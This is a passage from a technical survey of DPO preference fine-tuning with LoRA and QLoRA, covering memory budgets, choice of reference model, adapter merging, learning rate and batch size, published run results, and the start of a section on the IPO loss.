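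A 7B model now needs 3.5 GB for the backbone, 0.1 GB for scaling constants and 0.64 GB for the adapters and their optimiser, or about 4.2 GB before activations and logits. Real backbones are somewhat larger. Dettmers and colleagues give 5.0 GB for LLaMA 7B, partly because common implementations keep the token embeddings and the output layer in 16 bits.

*BA-DPO* reports peak memory use of 17.7 GB for a DPO run on Mistral 7B with LoRA, a 16-bit backbone and sequences of up to 1,280 tokens. The weights take up about 14.5 GB of that, and everything else takes roughly 3 GB. With a 4-bit backbone, the same run should need 7 or 8 GB, which fits easily on a 24 GB consumer card. The spare memory can be used for longer answers or more pairs at a time.

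### Switching the adapter off

These budgets contain no second model. The backbone never changes and the adapter starts at zero, so the backbone alone is the starting policy, which is what DPO needs as its reference. The training code runs each pair twice through the same network:

```
policy_logp = logp(model, pair)          # adapter on

with no_gradient(), adapter_off(model):
    reference_logp = logp(model, pair)   # backbone alone
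```

*Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) gives a memory-saving reason for using LoRA in the DPO stage of Hermes 3, a family of chat models based on Llama 3.1: it removes the need to keep a separate reference model in memory. The saving grows with the size of the model. A 16-bit reference copy of the largest Hermes 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, would take 810 GB.

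Switching off the adapter gives the wrong reference model if the backbone alone is not the model that DPO started from. This easily happens when the SFT stage also used LoRA. If the SFT adapter was never merged into the backbone and DPO continues to train it, switching it off gives the pretrained model from before SFT. If SFT had raised the log-probability of a preferred answer by 30 and that of the rejected one by 20, the margin at a $\beta$ of 0.1 would be 1 before the first DPO update. The pair would count as partly learned, and the KL penalty behind the loss would pull the policy towards a model that cannot yet follow instructions. A loss clearly different from 0.693 at the first step is a sign of this problem.

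One way to use the SFT model as the reference is to merge the SFT adapter into the 16-bit weights, quantise the result and start DPO with a new adapter. Another is to keep a frozen copy of the SFT adapter, which takes up only 80 MB at rank 16, and switch to it for the reference pass. Hugging Face's trainer uses the starting policy as the reference by default, but anyone writing a custom loop has to set this up themselves.

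With QLoRA, the reference is the 4-bit model, including its rounding errors. The policy starts with the same errors, so the log-ratios still start at exactly zero. Pairing a 4-bit policy with a 16-bit reference would be worse. If rounding lowered the log-probability of each token by 0.01, a 500-token answer would start with a log-ratio of −5. Some of that would cancel between the two answers in a pair, but a difference would remain if their lengths differed. However, using the 4-bit reference means that the KL penalty ties the policy to the quantised model, so any damage from quantisation is part of the baseline.

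### Computing reference log-probabilities in advance

The other way to avoid a second model is to compute the two reference log-probabilities for each pair before training and save them. The saved values take up about 2 MB for the 259,000 pairs in the Dolci experiments. This also works with full fine-tuning, where it removes 14 GB from the memory budget for a 7B model, and it works with any reference, however it was made. If the reference includes an unmerged SFT adapter, the adapter just has to be switched on while the reference scores the answers.

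Computing the reference log-probabilities before training saves work only if they are reused across epochs or runs. The reference pass makes up about a third of the computation in a LoRA run, so a search over nine combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate takes about 30% less computation if all nine share one saved set. *BA-DPO* uses one set per dataset for all its methods and random seeds.

The saved log-probabilities are valid only for the same reference model, precision and tokens, so they can't be reused if a later run cuts off long answers at a different length. They also don't cover answers that the policy generates during training, whereas the adapter-off method can score any answer. Hugging Face's trainer does not allow precomputation with streamed datasets or when the reference is updated during the run. Updating the reference also isn't possible with adapters unless the trainer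 keeps a separate reference model. Some later losses need no reference model, which makes both techniques unnecessary.

### How adapters compare with full training

Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Dettmers and colleagues trained T5 models to follow written instructions and found no loss of quality in models of up to 3 billion parameters. At that size, full fine-tuning scored 54.9, LoRA 55.4 and QLoRA 55.3 for overlap with reference answers. At 11 billion, LoRA scored 60.7 and QLoRA 60.9, about a point below the 62.0 listed for full fine-tuning, which the team did not rerun.

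The QLoRA experiments on LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters compared QLoRA only with 16-bit LoRA. Average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 53.1% for QLoRA and 53.0% for LoRA, so storing the backbone in 4 bits did not measurably reduce accuracy. But as *Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this did not establish that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at 33 and 65 billion parameters. The experiments also did not use a preference loss, and even on Anthropic HH the models were trained only on the preferred replies.

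Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more carefully, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, ranks from 1 to 512 and a separate learning-rate sweep for each setting. In supervised fine-tuning, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning, while low ranks kept up at first and then fell behind. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning.

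The lab attributes the difference to how much information the model has to learn. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the model something with every token, but this kind of reinforcement learning provides only about one bit per answer. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each therefore yields about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for an 8B model has 3 million parameters.

The lab didn't test DPO, but if the argument carries over, a modest rank should be enough, because the 60,000 labels in UltraFeedback contain at most 60,000 bits. However, counting labels is a less reliable way to estimate how much the adapter must learn in DPO. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers itself, so the reward is the only new information. Offline preference pairs often come from other models, so the policy can also learn from how those answers are written. A large dataset of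 such pairs might therefore exceed a small adapter's capacity sooner than you would expect from the number of labels.

Few studies directly compare LoRA with full fine-tuning under DPO. *BA-DPO* does so with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, measuring how strongly DPO picks up a bias in the labels and how much of that bias a corrected loss removes. LoRA, at ten times the learning rate used for full fine-tuning, gave the same results within the variation between random seeds. This supports using LoRA in place of full fine-tuning in that experiment, but the test is narrow and the model is small.

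*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compares LoRA with QLoRA on 7B models, using both SFT and DPO. Each setting was run with five random seeds, and a DPO run took 60 to 90 minutes on one 40 GB A100. LoRA and QLoRA performed similarly.

The starting model made a far larger difference, so DPO with adapters still needs an SFT stage first. After DPO on pairs labelled for helpfulness, Mistral 7B without instruction tuning fell from 1.26 to −9.38 on a toxicity measure where higher is better, while the instruction-tuned version rose from 1.27 to 2.17.

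*From Baselines to Preferences* (2026) also runs DPO with LoRA and QLoRA, but it trains models to classify texts about mental health, so it provides little evidence about writing answers. None of these papers compares full, LoRA and QLoRA training on the same DPO task. The case that 4-bit DPO matches full DPO therefore depends on combining separate results, which show that LoRA matches full training in some settings and QLoRA matches LoRA in others.

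### Results from individual runs

Runs without a full fine-tuning baseline show what adapters can achieve, though not what they cost in quality. For Hermes 3, Teknium and colleagues compared the 8B model before and after DPO with rank-32 adapters:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT4All (common sense) | 72.03 | 72.30 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 40.17 | 41.26 |
| Big Bench (varied hard tasks) | 44.57 | 43.04 |
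| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.43 | 58.69 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 66.17 | 66.70 |
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 8.18 | 8.27 |

For the 70B and 405B models the improvement was negligible, so the team released the SFT versions. These models may already have learned from the SFT data most of what the pairs could teach them, or the DPO training may have been too light, so the result doesn't show that DPO or LoRA stops working in large models.

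Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, used DPO to train Mistral 7B to answer questions about AI policy documents, with LoRA and an 8-bit backbone on one 40 GB A100. The backbone took about 7 GB, twice as much as a 4-bit one, and left enough memory to process two pairs at a time. DPO hardly changed the results. Accuracy went from 0.605 to 0.601, and the share of claims that the retrieved documents supported rose from 0.78 to 0.80. This may have had more to do with the training data than with the 8-bit precision. With 2,000 questions and 16 pairs per update, the model received only about 125 updates, and the pairs mostly contrasted a detailed answer with a brief one from the same model.

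Quantised backbones are also used on much larger machines. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes DPO training of two 14B models, with 4-bit backbones and rank-16 adapters, on eight H100 GPUs. Accuracy did not level off until the fourth epoch for one model and the fifth for the other, so the usual single epoch may be too short for some adapter runs.

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) compared DPO adapters with prompting, which needs no training, as ways to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Adapters trained on pairs from the same benchmark used for testing moved the answers in the intended direction in all nine test settings. Instructing the model to take the perspective of someone from the target culture did so in eight, and carried over better to questions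 outside the benchmark.

### Training on one set of preferences after another

An adapter also makes it easy to save a model after one round of DPO and continue training on another dataset. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), Bhandari, Fay and colleagues tested how the later training affects the first set of preferences. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets in turn, using rank-32 adapters and a 16-bit backbone on one 48 GB card.

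The second round used the first round's adapter as the reference. The KL penalty behind the loss therefore covered only movement during that round, and didn't limit the policy's total drift from the original Llama model. Switching adapters off would have made the original model the reference, so the penalty would have covered movement over both rounds. Either choice can make sense.

To measure forgetting, Bhandari and colleagues used reward accuracy, always relative to the original model, so that 50% means no preference learned:

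| Trained first, then second | Accuracy on first set after round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH: harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Anthropic HH: helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |

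The later round of training erased about two thirds of the first round's gain in the worst case and slightly added to it in the best. Training on one goal helped with another when the two were compatible. In UltraFeedback, training on instruction following alone raised accuracy on the honesty pairs to 84.3%. The harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave such a strong signal that later training did not weaken what the model had learned from them.

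The gradients for the two goals were almost at right angles in every case, so the team suspects that forgetting comes from a more indirect kind of drift, rather than from the second dataset pushing the weights in the opposite direction from the first. The evidence covers only the adapter weights and one random seed. The accuracies were also measured on fixed answers, and the earlier experiments with Pythia showed that such scores can improve while the policy's own answers get worse.

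### Layers, rank and learning rate

Adapters should go on all the large weight matrices. Early LoRA work put them only on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Dettmers and colleagues could not match full fine-tuning with this setup, and Thinking Machines Lab found that the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers matter most. Adapters on the MLPs at rank 128 did better than adapters on attention at rank 256, with about 250 million parameters in each case.

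The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Runs of under about 100 steps may need a rate nearer 15 times higher, because the adapter changes the model slowly while $B$ is close to zero. The lab has no full explanation for the factor of ten, but work on DPO often uses it. *BA-DPO* and *Taming LLMs by Scaling Learning Rates with Gradient Grouping* (2025) both use 5 × 10⁻⁷ for full training and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for LoRA, and Hugging Face suggests about 10⁻⁵ for adapters. LoRA can also be more sensitive to large batches than full fine-tuning.

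A learning rate copied from another LoRA run means little without its $\alpha$. Thinking Machines Lab shows that with Adam and the usual starting values, the size of the first updates depends on $\alpha$ times the learning rate, and not on the rank. By that measure, published DPO runs differ enormously:

| Run | Rank | $\alpha$ | Learning rate | $\alpha$ × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teknium and colleagues, 8B | 32 | 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00005 |
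| *BA-DPO*, 8B | 32 | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0003 |
| *A Deep Dive*, 7B | 16 | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0016 |
| *LLMs Can Teach Themselves*, 14B | 16 | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0016 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, 8B | 32 | 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0064 |

The last value is more than 100 times the first. Hermes 3 used RMSProp rather than Adam, but the two optimisers scale gradients in much the same way, so the model's small gains may partly reflect very small updates. The lab's factor of ten comes from runs with $\alpha$ at 32. Applying it to a full fine-tuning learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ as the centre of a search, and the rate should be halved if $\alpha$ is 64.

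### Merging the adapter into the model

After training, one can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the backbone. Merging removes the few extra multiplications that a separate adapter requires. It leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged when the backbone is 16-bit, but a 4-bit backbone can be merged in several ways that produce different models.

The safest option is to convert the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and add the adapter to them. Apart from minor rounding, this gives the model that DPO trained, but it takes 14 GB again. Adding the adapter to the original 16-bit weights gives a slightly different model, because DPO trained the adapter alongside the rounded weights. This model may be better or worse, so it needs its own evaluation.

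Merging the adapter into the backbone and then quantising again can undo the training. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.03 became 0.027, and the next level up was 0.035. If the adapter adds 0.001, the merged weight is 0.028, which rounds back to 0.027. DPO's changes are typically this small, since 2,000 full fine-tuning steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ can move a weight by only about 0.001. Weights read back from 4-bit storage sit exactly on a level, so quantising them again in the same blocks would erase most of the adapter. Merging into the original 16-bit weights before quantising erases less of it, because those weights lie between levels. A small change pushes some of them to the next level, so the average effect survives with added noise. Serving the 4-bit backbone with a separate 16-bit adapter avoids the problem.

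A different approach reduces the rounding error before training starts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoftQ*, choose the quantised matrix $Q$ and the initial adapter together, so that their sum is as close as possible to the original weights:

$$\min_{Q,\,A,\,B}\; \lVert W - Q - BA \rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared errors. The method quantises $W$, fits the best low-rank approximation to the error, subtracts that approximation from $W$ and quantises the result, repeating this a few times.

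The benefit is large at very low precision. With 2-bit weights and rank-16 adapters, DeBERTa, a small language-understanding model, reached 84.7% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 75.4% for QLoRA and 90.4% for 16-bit LoRA. At 4 bits, where quantisation harms performance less, Li and colleagues improved on QLoRA by 1.1 and 0.8 points on two summarisation tasks. They did not test DPO.

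LoftQ also prevents DPO from using the model with its adapter switched off as the reference, because the adapter doesn't start at zero. Switching it off removes the initial correction for quantisation error and leaves only the quantised backbone $Q$, which is not the model that training started from. DPO with LoftQ therefore needs either a frozen copy of the initial adapter or reference log-probabilities computed with that adapter on before training.

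## Batch size and its link to the learning rate

A 24 GB card training a 7B model can process only a few preference pairs at a time, but most DPO recipes average the gradient over 16 to 128 pairs before each update. Gradient accumulation makes up the difference. The training code processes a few pairs, adds their gradients to a running total, and changes the weights only after several such rounds. The effective batch size is the number of pairs behind one update:

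$$B = \text{pairs per device} \times \text{devices} \times \text{accumulation steps}$$

With one device, 2 pairs per device and 8 gradient accumulation steps, the effective batch is 16 pairs, or 32 sequences, because each pair has two answers. One epoch over 11,000 pairs then takes 688 updates, compared with 86 at an effective batch of 128 pairs.

Activation memory depends on how many pairs the card processes at once, here 2 of the 16 in the batch. In ordinary DPO, the loss on one pair doesn't depend on the other pairs in the batch, so eight rounds of 2 pairs give the same average gradient as 16 pairs at once. Two variants, β-DPO and KTO, compute part of their loss from the batch, so splitting it can change their gradient.

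Published batch sizes are not always clear. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* lists a global batch size of 4 with 8 accumulation steps on four cards, but even one pair per card would make the global batch size 32. Multiplying the pairs per card, accumulation steps and number of cards is a worthwhile check before copying a recipe.

### Noise, updates and learning rate

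A larger batch makes each update less noisy, reduces the number of updates per epoch and changes the learning rate that works best. Experiments that don't separate these effects can lead to opposite conclusions about batch size.

Averaging over $B$ independent pairs divides the random part of the gradient by $\sqrt{B}$, so going from 16 to 128 pairs divides it by about 2.8. Suppose 16% of labels are wrong, and each pair pushes the policy one unit in the right or wrong direction. Then 16% of single-pair updates go the wrong way, but with 16 pairs per update, wrong labels outnumber right ones in fewer than one batch in 3,000.

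However, errors also average out over successive updates. In plain gradient descent, 16 updates on one pair each, at a sixteenth of the learning rate, have nearly the same effect as a single update on all 16 pairs. Small batches become a problem when the learning rate is too high for this averaging to work.

The number of updates limits how far Adam can move the weights. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 688 updates can move a weight by about 0.00034, but 86 can move it by only about 0.00004. Raising the batch size without changing the learning rate or the number of epochs therefore has much the same effect as training for less time.

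A larger batch usually needs a higher learning rate to compensate. One common rule raises the rate in proportion to the batch size, and another, often recommended for Adam, raises it with the square root. For a batch eight times as large, the rules give factors of 8 and 2.8. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, measured a factor of 5.6 when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on mathematics with LoRA. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs:

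| Learning rate | Batch 16 | Batch 64 | Batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.9 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 18.0 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11.7 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 | 13.3 | 17.0 |

Comparing the three batch sizes at a learning rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ would favour the smallest by 4 points, while comparing them at 1.1 × 10⁻³ would favour the largest by almost 9. When each batch size uses its best learning rate, the three scores are within half a point of each other. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a small or medium batch and using the search budget to tune the learning rate.

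### Sweeps with the DPO loss

That experiment used supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, the most informative results come from the Apertus sweep described earlier, which covered batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512. Its ten best runs include all three sizes, and the Apertus team concluded that batch size had little effect. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the average scores for batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512 were 51.4, 51.4 and 51.9 with $\beta$ at 0.05, and 51.5, 51.6 and 51.8 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The largest batch size gave slightly higher scores at both values of $\beta$, but differences this small could be due to chance.

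Scores on individual benchmarks changed more than the average. The table shows the five runs with a $\beta$ of 0.05, sorted by learning rate divided by batch size. For a fixed amount of data, this ratio is proportional to the learning rate times the number of updates, so it roughly indicates how far training can move the weights.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Rate ÷ batch | TruthfulQA | DROP (reading) | ToxiGen (toxic language) | Average of 16 |
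|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | | | 54.5 | 42.7 | 78.5 | 47.8 |
| 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 58.6 | 45.9 | 73.6 | 51.6 |
| 512 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 59.8 | 45.1 | 64.4 | 51.9 |
| 512 | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 62.4 | 43.4 | 56.8 | 51.4 |
| 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 61.3 | 43.9 | 57.1 | 51.4 |
| 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 64.7 | 41.2 | 56.8 | 51.4 |

As the ratio rises, TruthfulQA improves, while DROP and ToxiGen get worse. The two runs with the same ratio have similar scores, even though one used twice the batch size and learning rate of the other. The matching pair with $\beta$ at 0.1 also had similar averages, 51.7 and 51.6. So in this range, a smaller batch at a fixed learning rate seems to act mainly as a longer training run, and doubling both settings seems to have little net effect. This is only an inference from the ten best of 60 runs, and the weaker runs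 might not fit the pattern.

Other DPO work adds little evidence. Chen and colleagues searched over batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 for GPT-2, but did not report results for each size separately. Mahadik and colleagues did not vary the batch size.

In *SmolTulu*, Alrashed (2024) trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models with DPO, one with a batch size of 12 and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷, the other with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The small-batch model scored 67.7% on IFEval and the large-batch model 56.6%, and Alrashed argues that small models benefit from a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size. But the two models also had different SFT stages, after which they scored 61.0% and 47.8%. DPO added 6.7 points in the small-batch run and 8.8 in the large-batch run, so the gap was already present after SFT and DPO narrowed it. On the mathematics test GSM8K, DPO added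 2.6 points in the small-batch run and 1.9 in the large-batch run. Because batch size and learning rate changed together, their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

### Batch sizes in published recipes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 32 to 128 as the optimal batch size for DPO and warns of severe gradient noise below 32. Many recipes fall in that range. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which compare ways of building preference pairs, used batches of 128 and 32 respectively. Tülu 3, a family of open models whose recipe many later projects copied, also used 128.

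Runs with adapters often use less. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) trained a 32B model on one H200 card with a batch of 16, and *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025), which tests adapters on different groups of layers, also used 16. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 64. The last five rows of the table are LoRA runs:

| Run | Effective batch | Learning rate |
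|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | 128 | 3 to 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *What Matters in Data for DPO?* | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* | 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Bhandari and colleagues, Anthropic HH | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *Towards Spec Learning* | 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Hierarchical Alignment* | 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
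| Bhandari and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

These numbers are what people used in practice, and we can't tell from them whether any of the choices was best. A batch size of 32 is probably not a hard lower limit, since the run with a batch of 8 clearly learned its first set of preferences.

The number of updates varies less than dataset size alone would suggest, because smaller datasets tend to go with smaller batches. *Hierarchical Alignment* used 625 updates on 10,000 pairs. Bhandari and colleagues used about 281 per round on Anthropic HH and 875 on UltraFeedback, so the runs behind their forgetting results differ in length as well as in dataset.

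### What supervised training shows about adapters

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at several batch sizes, using 10,000 reasoning examples. At a batch size of 32, LoRA was slightly behind but caught up over time. At larger batch sizes the gap was wider and persisted, and raising the rank did not help. The lab suspects that LoRA's product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a full weight matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss at small batch sizes, so someone using a small batch might never see the wider gap.

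Too few updates can also make large batches look bad. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics examples at a fixed learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Accuracy was roughly stable for batches of 16 to 64, but fell from 72.7% to 65.3% at 256, where one epoch has only 391 updates. Because the learning rate wasn't adjusted for batch size, the drop doesn't show that a batch of 256 is inherently worse.

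Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 100,000 mathematics examples, tuning the learning rate separately for each of nine batch sizes. The choice of batch size still changed accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy held steady up to a certain batch size and then declined, so the largest batch before the decline makes the best use of the hardware.

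That threshold stayed about the same for ranks from 32 to 256 and for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but it was higher for larger datasets. Lee and Lee therefore suggest finding the batch size with a smaller model and a low rank, but on the full dataset.

They also ran every batch size for the same 200 updates, so runs with larger batches used more data. Larger batches then did better, until the gains stopped. Much of the drop in performance in the one-epoch runs therefore came from having too few updates, which a higher learning rate could not fully make up for. The best learning rate rose with batch size at first and then fell, which neither of the usual scaling rules predicts.

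Their theoretical argument for the role of dataset size is weaker. It uses the gradient noise scale, the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the full gradient. When this is large, averaging over more examples helps. For a simplified problem with $N$ examples and rank $r$, Lee and Lee derive an expected noise scale of

$$\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{simple}}] = \frac{rN}{r-2}$$

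At rank 32 this is 1.07 times $N$, and at rank 256 it is 1.01 times $N$, so rank hardly matters. But the labels in this problem are random and unrelated to the inputs, so the full gradient is only sampling noise and shrinks as the dataset grows. With real labels, part of the gradient would remain however large the dataset became. The noise scale would then stop growing in proportion to $N$, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

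Two papers, one by Lee and Lee and the other by Lee, Ko and colleagues, disagree about whether batch size or learning rate deserves more attention, but their measurements are compatible. The table in *Learning Rate Matters* covers only batches of 16 to 128, where tuned scores were nearly equal, and the paper also notes that the best achievable score declines at very large batches. The spread of more than 10 points in the other paper comes from a wider range of batch sizes.

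### Very small batches and the case against accumulation

Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, trained with batches as small as one sequence. They argue that small batches have a reputation for instability because people leave Adam's decay rate $\beta_2$ unchanged when they shrink the batch. This setting (unrelated to DPO's $\beta$) determines how quickly old gradients fade from Adam's running average of squared gradients. At a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, a gradient's influence halves after about 13.5 updates. That covers 216 sequences at a batch size of 16 but only 13 or 14 at a batch size of 1, which makes the average erratic.

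Their remedy is to keep the half-life constant in terms of data. When the batch size changes from $B$ to $B'$, the new decay rate is

$$\beta_2' = \beta_2^{\,B'/B}$$

When Adam's β2 was raised for smaller batches, for example from 0.95 at batch size 16 to about 0.997 at batch size 1, small batches performed as well as large ones or better, and were less sensitive to the learning rate. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, including a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but the method also worked for full fine-tuning of Gemma 3 4B on mathematics. In a search on a 30-million-parameter model, the best learning rate rose only about threefold as the batch size grew from 1 to 1,024, whereas the square-root rule would give a factor of 32.

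Marek and colleagues therefore advise against gradient accumulation on a single device. They recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware busy, which on one card can be as little as a few thousand tokens. Two preference pairs with sequences of 1,000 tokens contain 4,000. They argue partly that accumulation needs memory to store gradients, but this hardly matters for LoRA, since 32-bit gradients for the 40 million adapter weights in the earlier example take only 160 MB. The remaining argument is that accumulation reduces noise but leaves fewer updates, which may not be a worthwhile trade.

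### What carries over to DPO

The arithmetic of updates and averaging applies to any loss, and so does the need to retune the learning rate after changing the batch size. However, large batches may not hurt DPO as much as they hurt supervised training. In the supervised experiments, large batches often did worse because the model hadn't trained enough. A DPO run can also get worse by training too much, so fewer updates may protect it from over-optimisation. In the Apertus results, a batch size of 512 did at least as well as 128, although these results come from an 8B model and don't isolate the effect of adapters.

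The noise may differ too, because a supervised example provides a target at every token, while a preference pair provides one noisy comparison. That could favour larger batches in DPO, but I don't know how large the effect is, so it is safer to treat the supervised thresholds as untested for DPO.

No published DPO experiment in this group tests the $\beta_2$ rule either. Many DPO recipes, including *Hierarchical Alignment*, keep $\beta_2$ at 0.999, which gives a half-life of 693 updates, or about 11,000 pairs at a batch size of 16. The instability that Marek and colleagues traced to a short half-life is therefore less likely to arise.

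For a single GPU and about 10,000 pairs, an effective batch size of 16 to 64 is a reasonable start, since it gives about 150 to 625 updates per epoch. Keeping it fixed during the search over $\beta$ and the learning rate avoids changing the number of updates as well. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, also needs checking against the number of updates. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* used 100 warm-up steps. With that setting, a one-epoch run of 86 updates would end before the learning rate reached its peak.

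### A QLoRA run with large loss spikes

A run by Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026), reported in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, shows why these numbers need checking. They used QLoRA to train Dolphin-Mistral-7B, a chat model, on 11,000 pairs from a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The main run took three epochs and 13 hours on two A6000 cards. They list a $\beta$ of 0.1, a batch size of 500 and a learning rate of "5\*10e-5", which literally means 5 × 10⁻⁴ but may be intended as 5 × 10⁻⁵. Either is high for DPO, particularly with their LoRA $\alpha$ of 128.

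The logged loss should start near 0.693, but it was 4.95 at step 500, 6.38 at step 1,500 and 33.75 at step 4,500. For a large negative margin, $-\log \sigma(m)$ is almost exactly $-m$, so a loss of 33.7 on one pair means a margin of about −33.7. Dividing by $\beta$ gives a log-ratio gap of about −337. Relative to the reference model, the policy had shifted towards the rejected answer by a factor of about $10^{146}$. If the logged value is an average over several pairs, at least one of them must have had a gap at least that large.

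The stated batch size of 500 does not fit the step count. Three epochs of 11,000 pairs make 33,000 pairs, which would take only 66 updates at that size, but the log reaches step 30,500. If each step is one update, the effective batch was close to 1. A batch of 500 over that many steps would mean processing 15 million pairs in 13 hours, or more than 300 per second, which is not plausible on two such cards. Every step that Yu and colleagues mention is a multiple of 500, so 500 may have been the logging interval. All this is inference, and the steps might instead count rounds of gradient accumulation, in which case the effective batch was larger.

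A batch of 1 with a high learning rate would explain the spikes, since each update would follow a single noisy pair at full step size. But Yu and colleagues did not establish the cause, and suggested unusual training examples or the learning rate. The later fall in the loss is not clear evidence of recovery. At step 11,500 the loss was still 1.02, worse than an untrained policy. It was 0.048 at step 22,500 and 0.015 at step 30,500. By the same inference, both steps fall in the third epoch, when the model had already seen every pair twice and could have memorised many of them.

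The trained model's results were mixed. On 100 knowledge questions, ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 0.304 to 0.228, while cosine similarity to the reference stayed at 0.960. Yu and colleagues also read the answers themselves. They saw no significant improvement on knowledge questions, but preferred the trained model's replies on some conversational prompts. Word overlap is a poor measure of quality, and a few hand-picked conversations are weak evidence of improvement. Yu and colleagues mention tuning the settings but report no controlled comparison of $\beta$ or batch size, so we can't tell from this run whether a larger batch, a lower learning rate or a different $\beta$ would have prevented the spikes.

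## Variants that change the loss or the kind of label

Whatever the values of $\beta$, the learning rate and the batch size, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, treats every label as correct, and requires both a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt. Each property causes problems with some kinds of data, and researchers have proposed other losses to address them.

### IPO and the infinite reward gap

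Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer has a 100% chance of winning only if the reward gap is infinite. If one answer wins every recorded comparison, the best-fitting gap is therefore infinite. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, because an infinite gap outweighs the KL penalty whatever its strength $\beta$.

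This is the usual situation in preference data. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. The correct reward gap is $\log 4$, or 1.39, but a dataset with one label per pair records a win rate of either 100% or 0%. Even with three independent labels per pair, all three agree 52% of the time. RLHF is less affected because its reward model, which DPO lacks, usually underfits. This keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty can still balance them.

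Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what DPO and RLHF maximise, which is in effect the log-odds of winning. Log-odds rise as much when a win probability goes from 99% to 99.6% as when it goes from 50% to 73%, and they have no upper limit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ as the log-ratios of the two answers, this leads to a squared loss:

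$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

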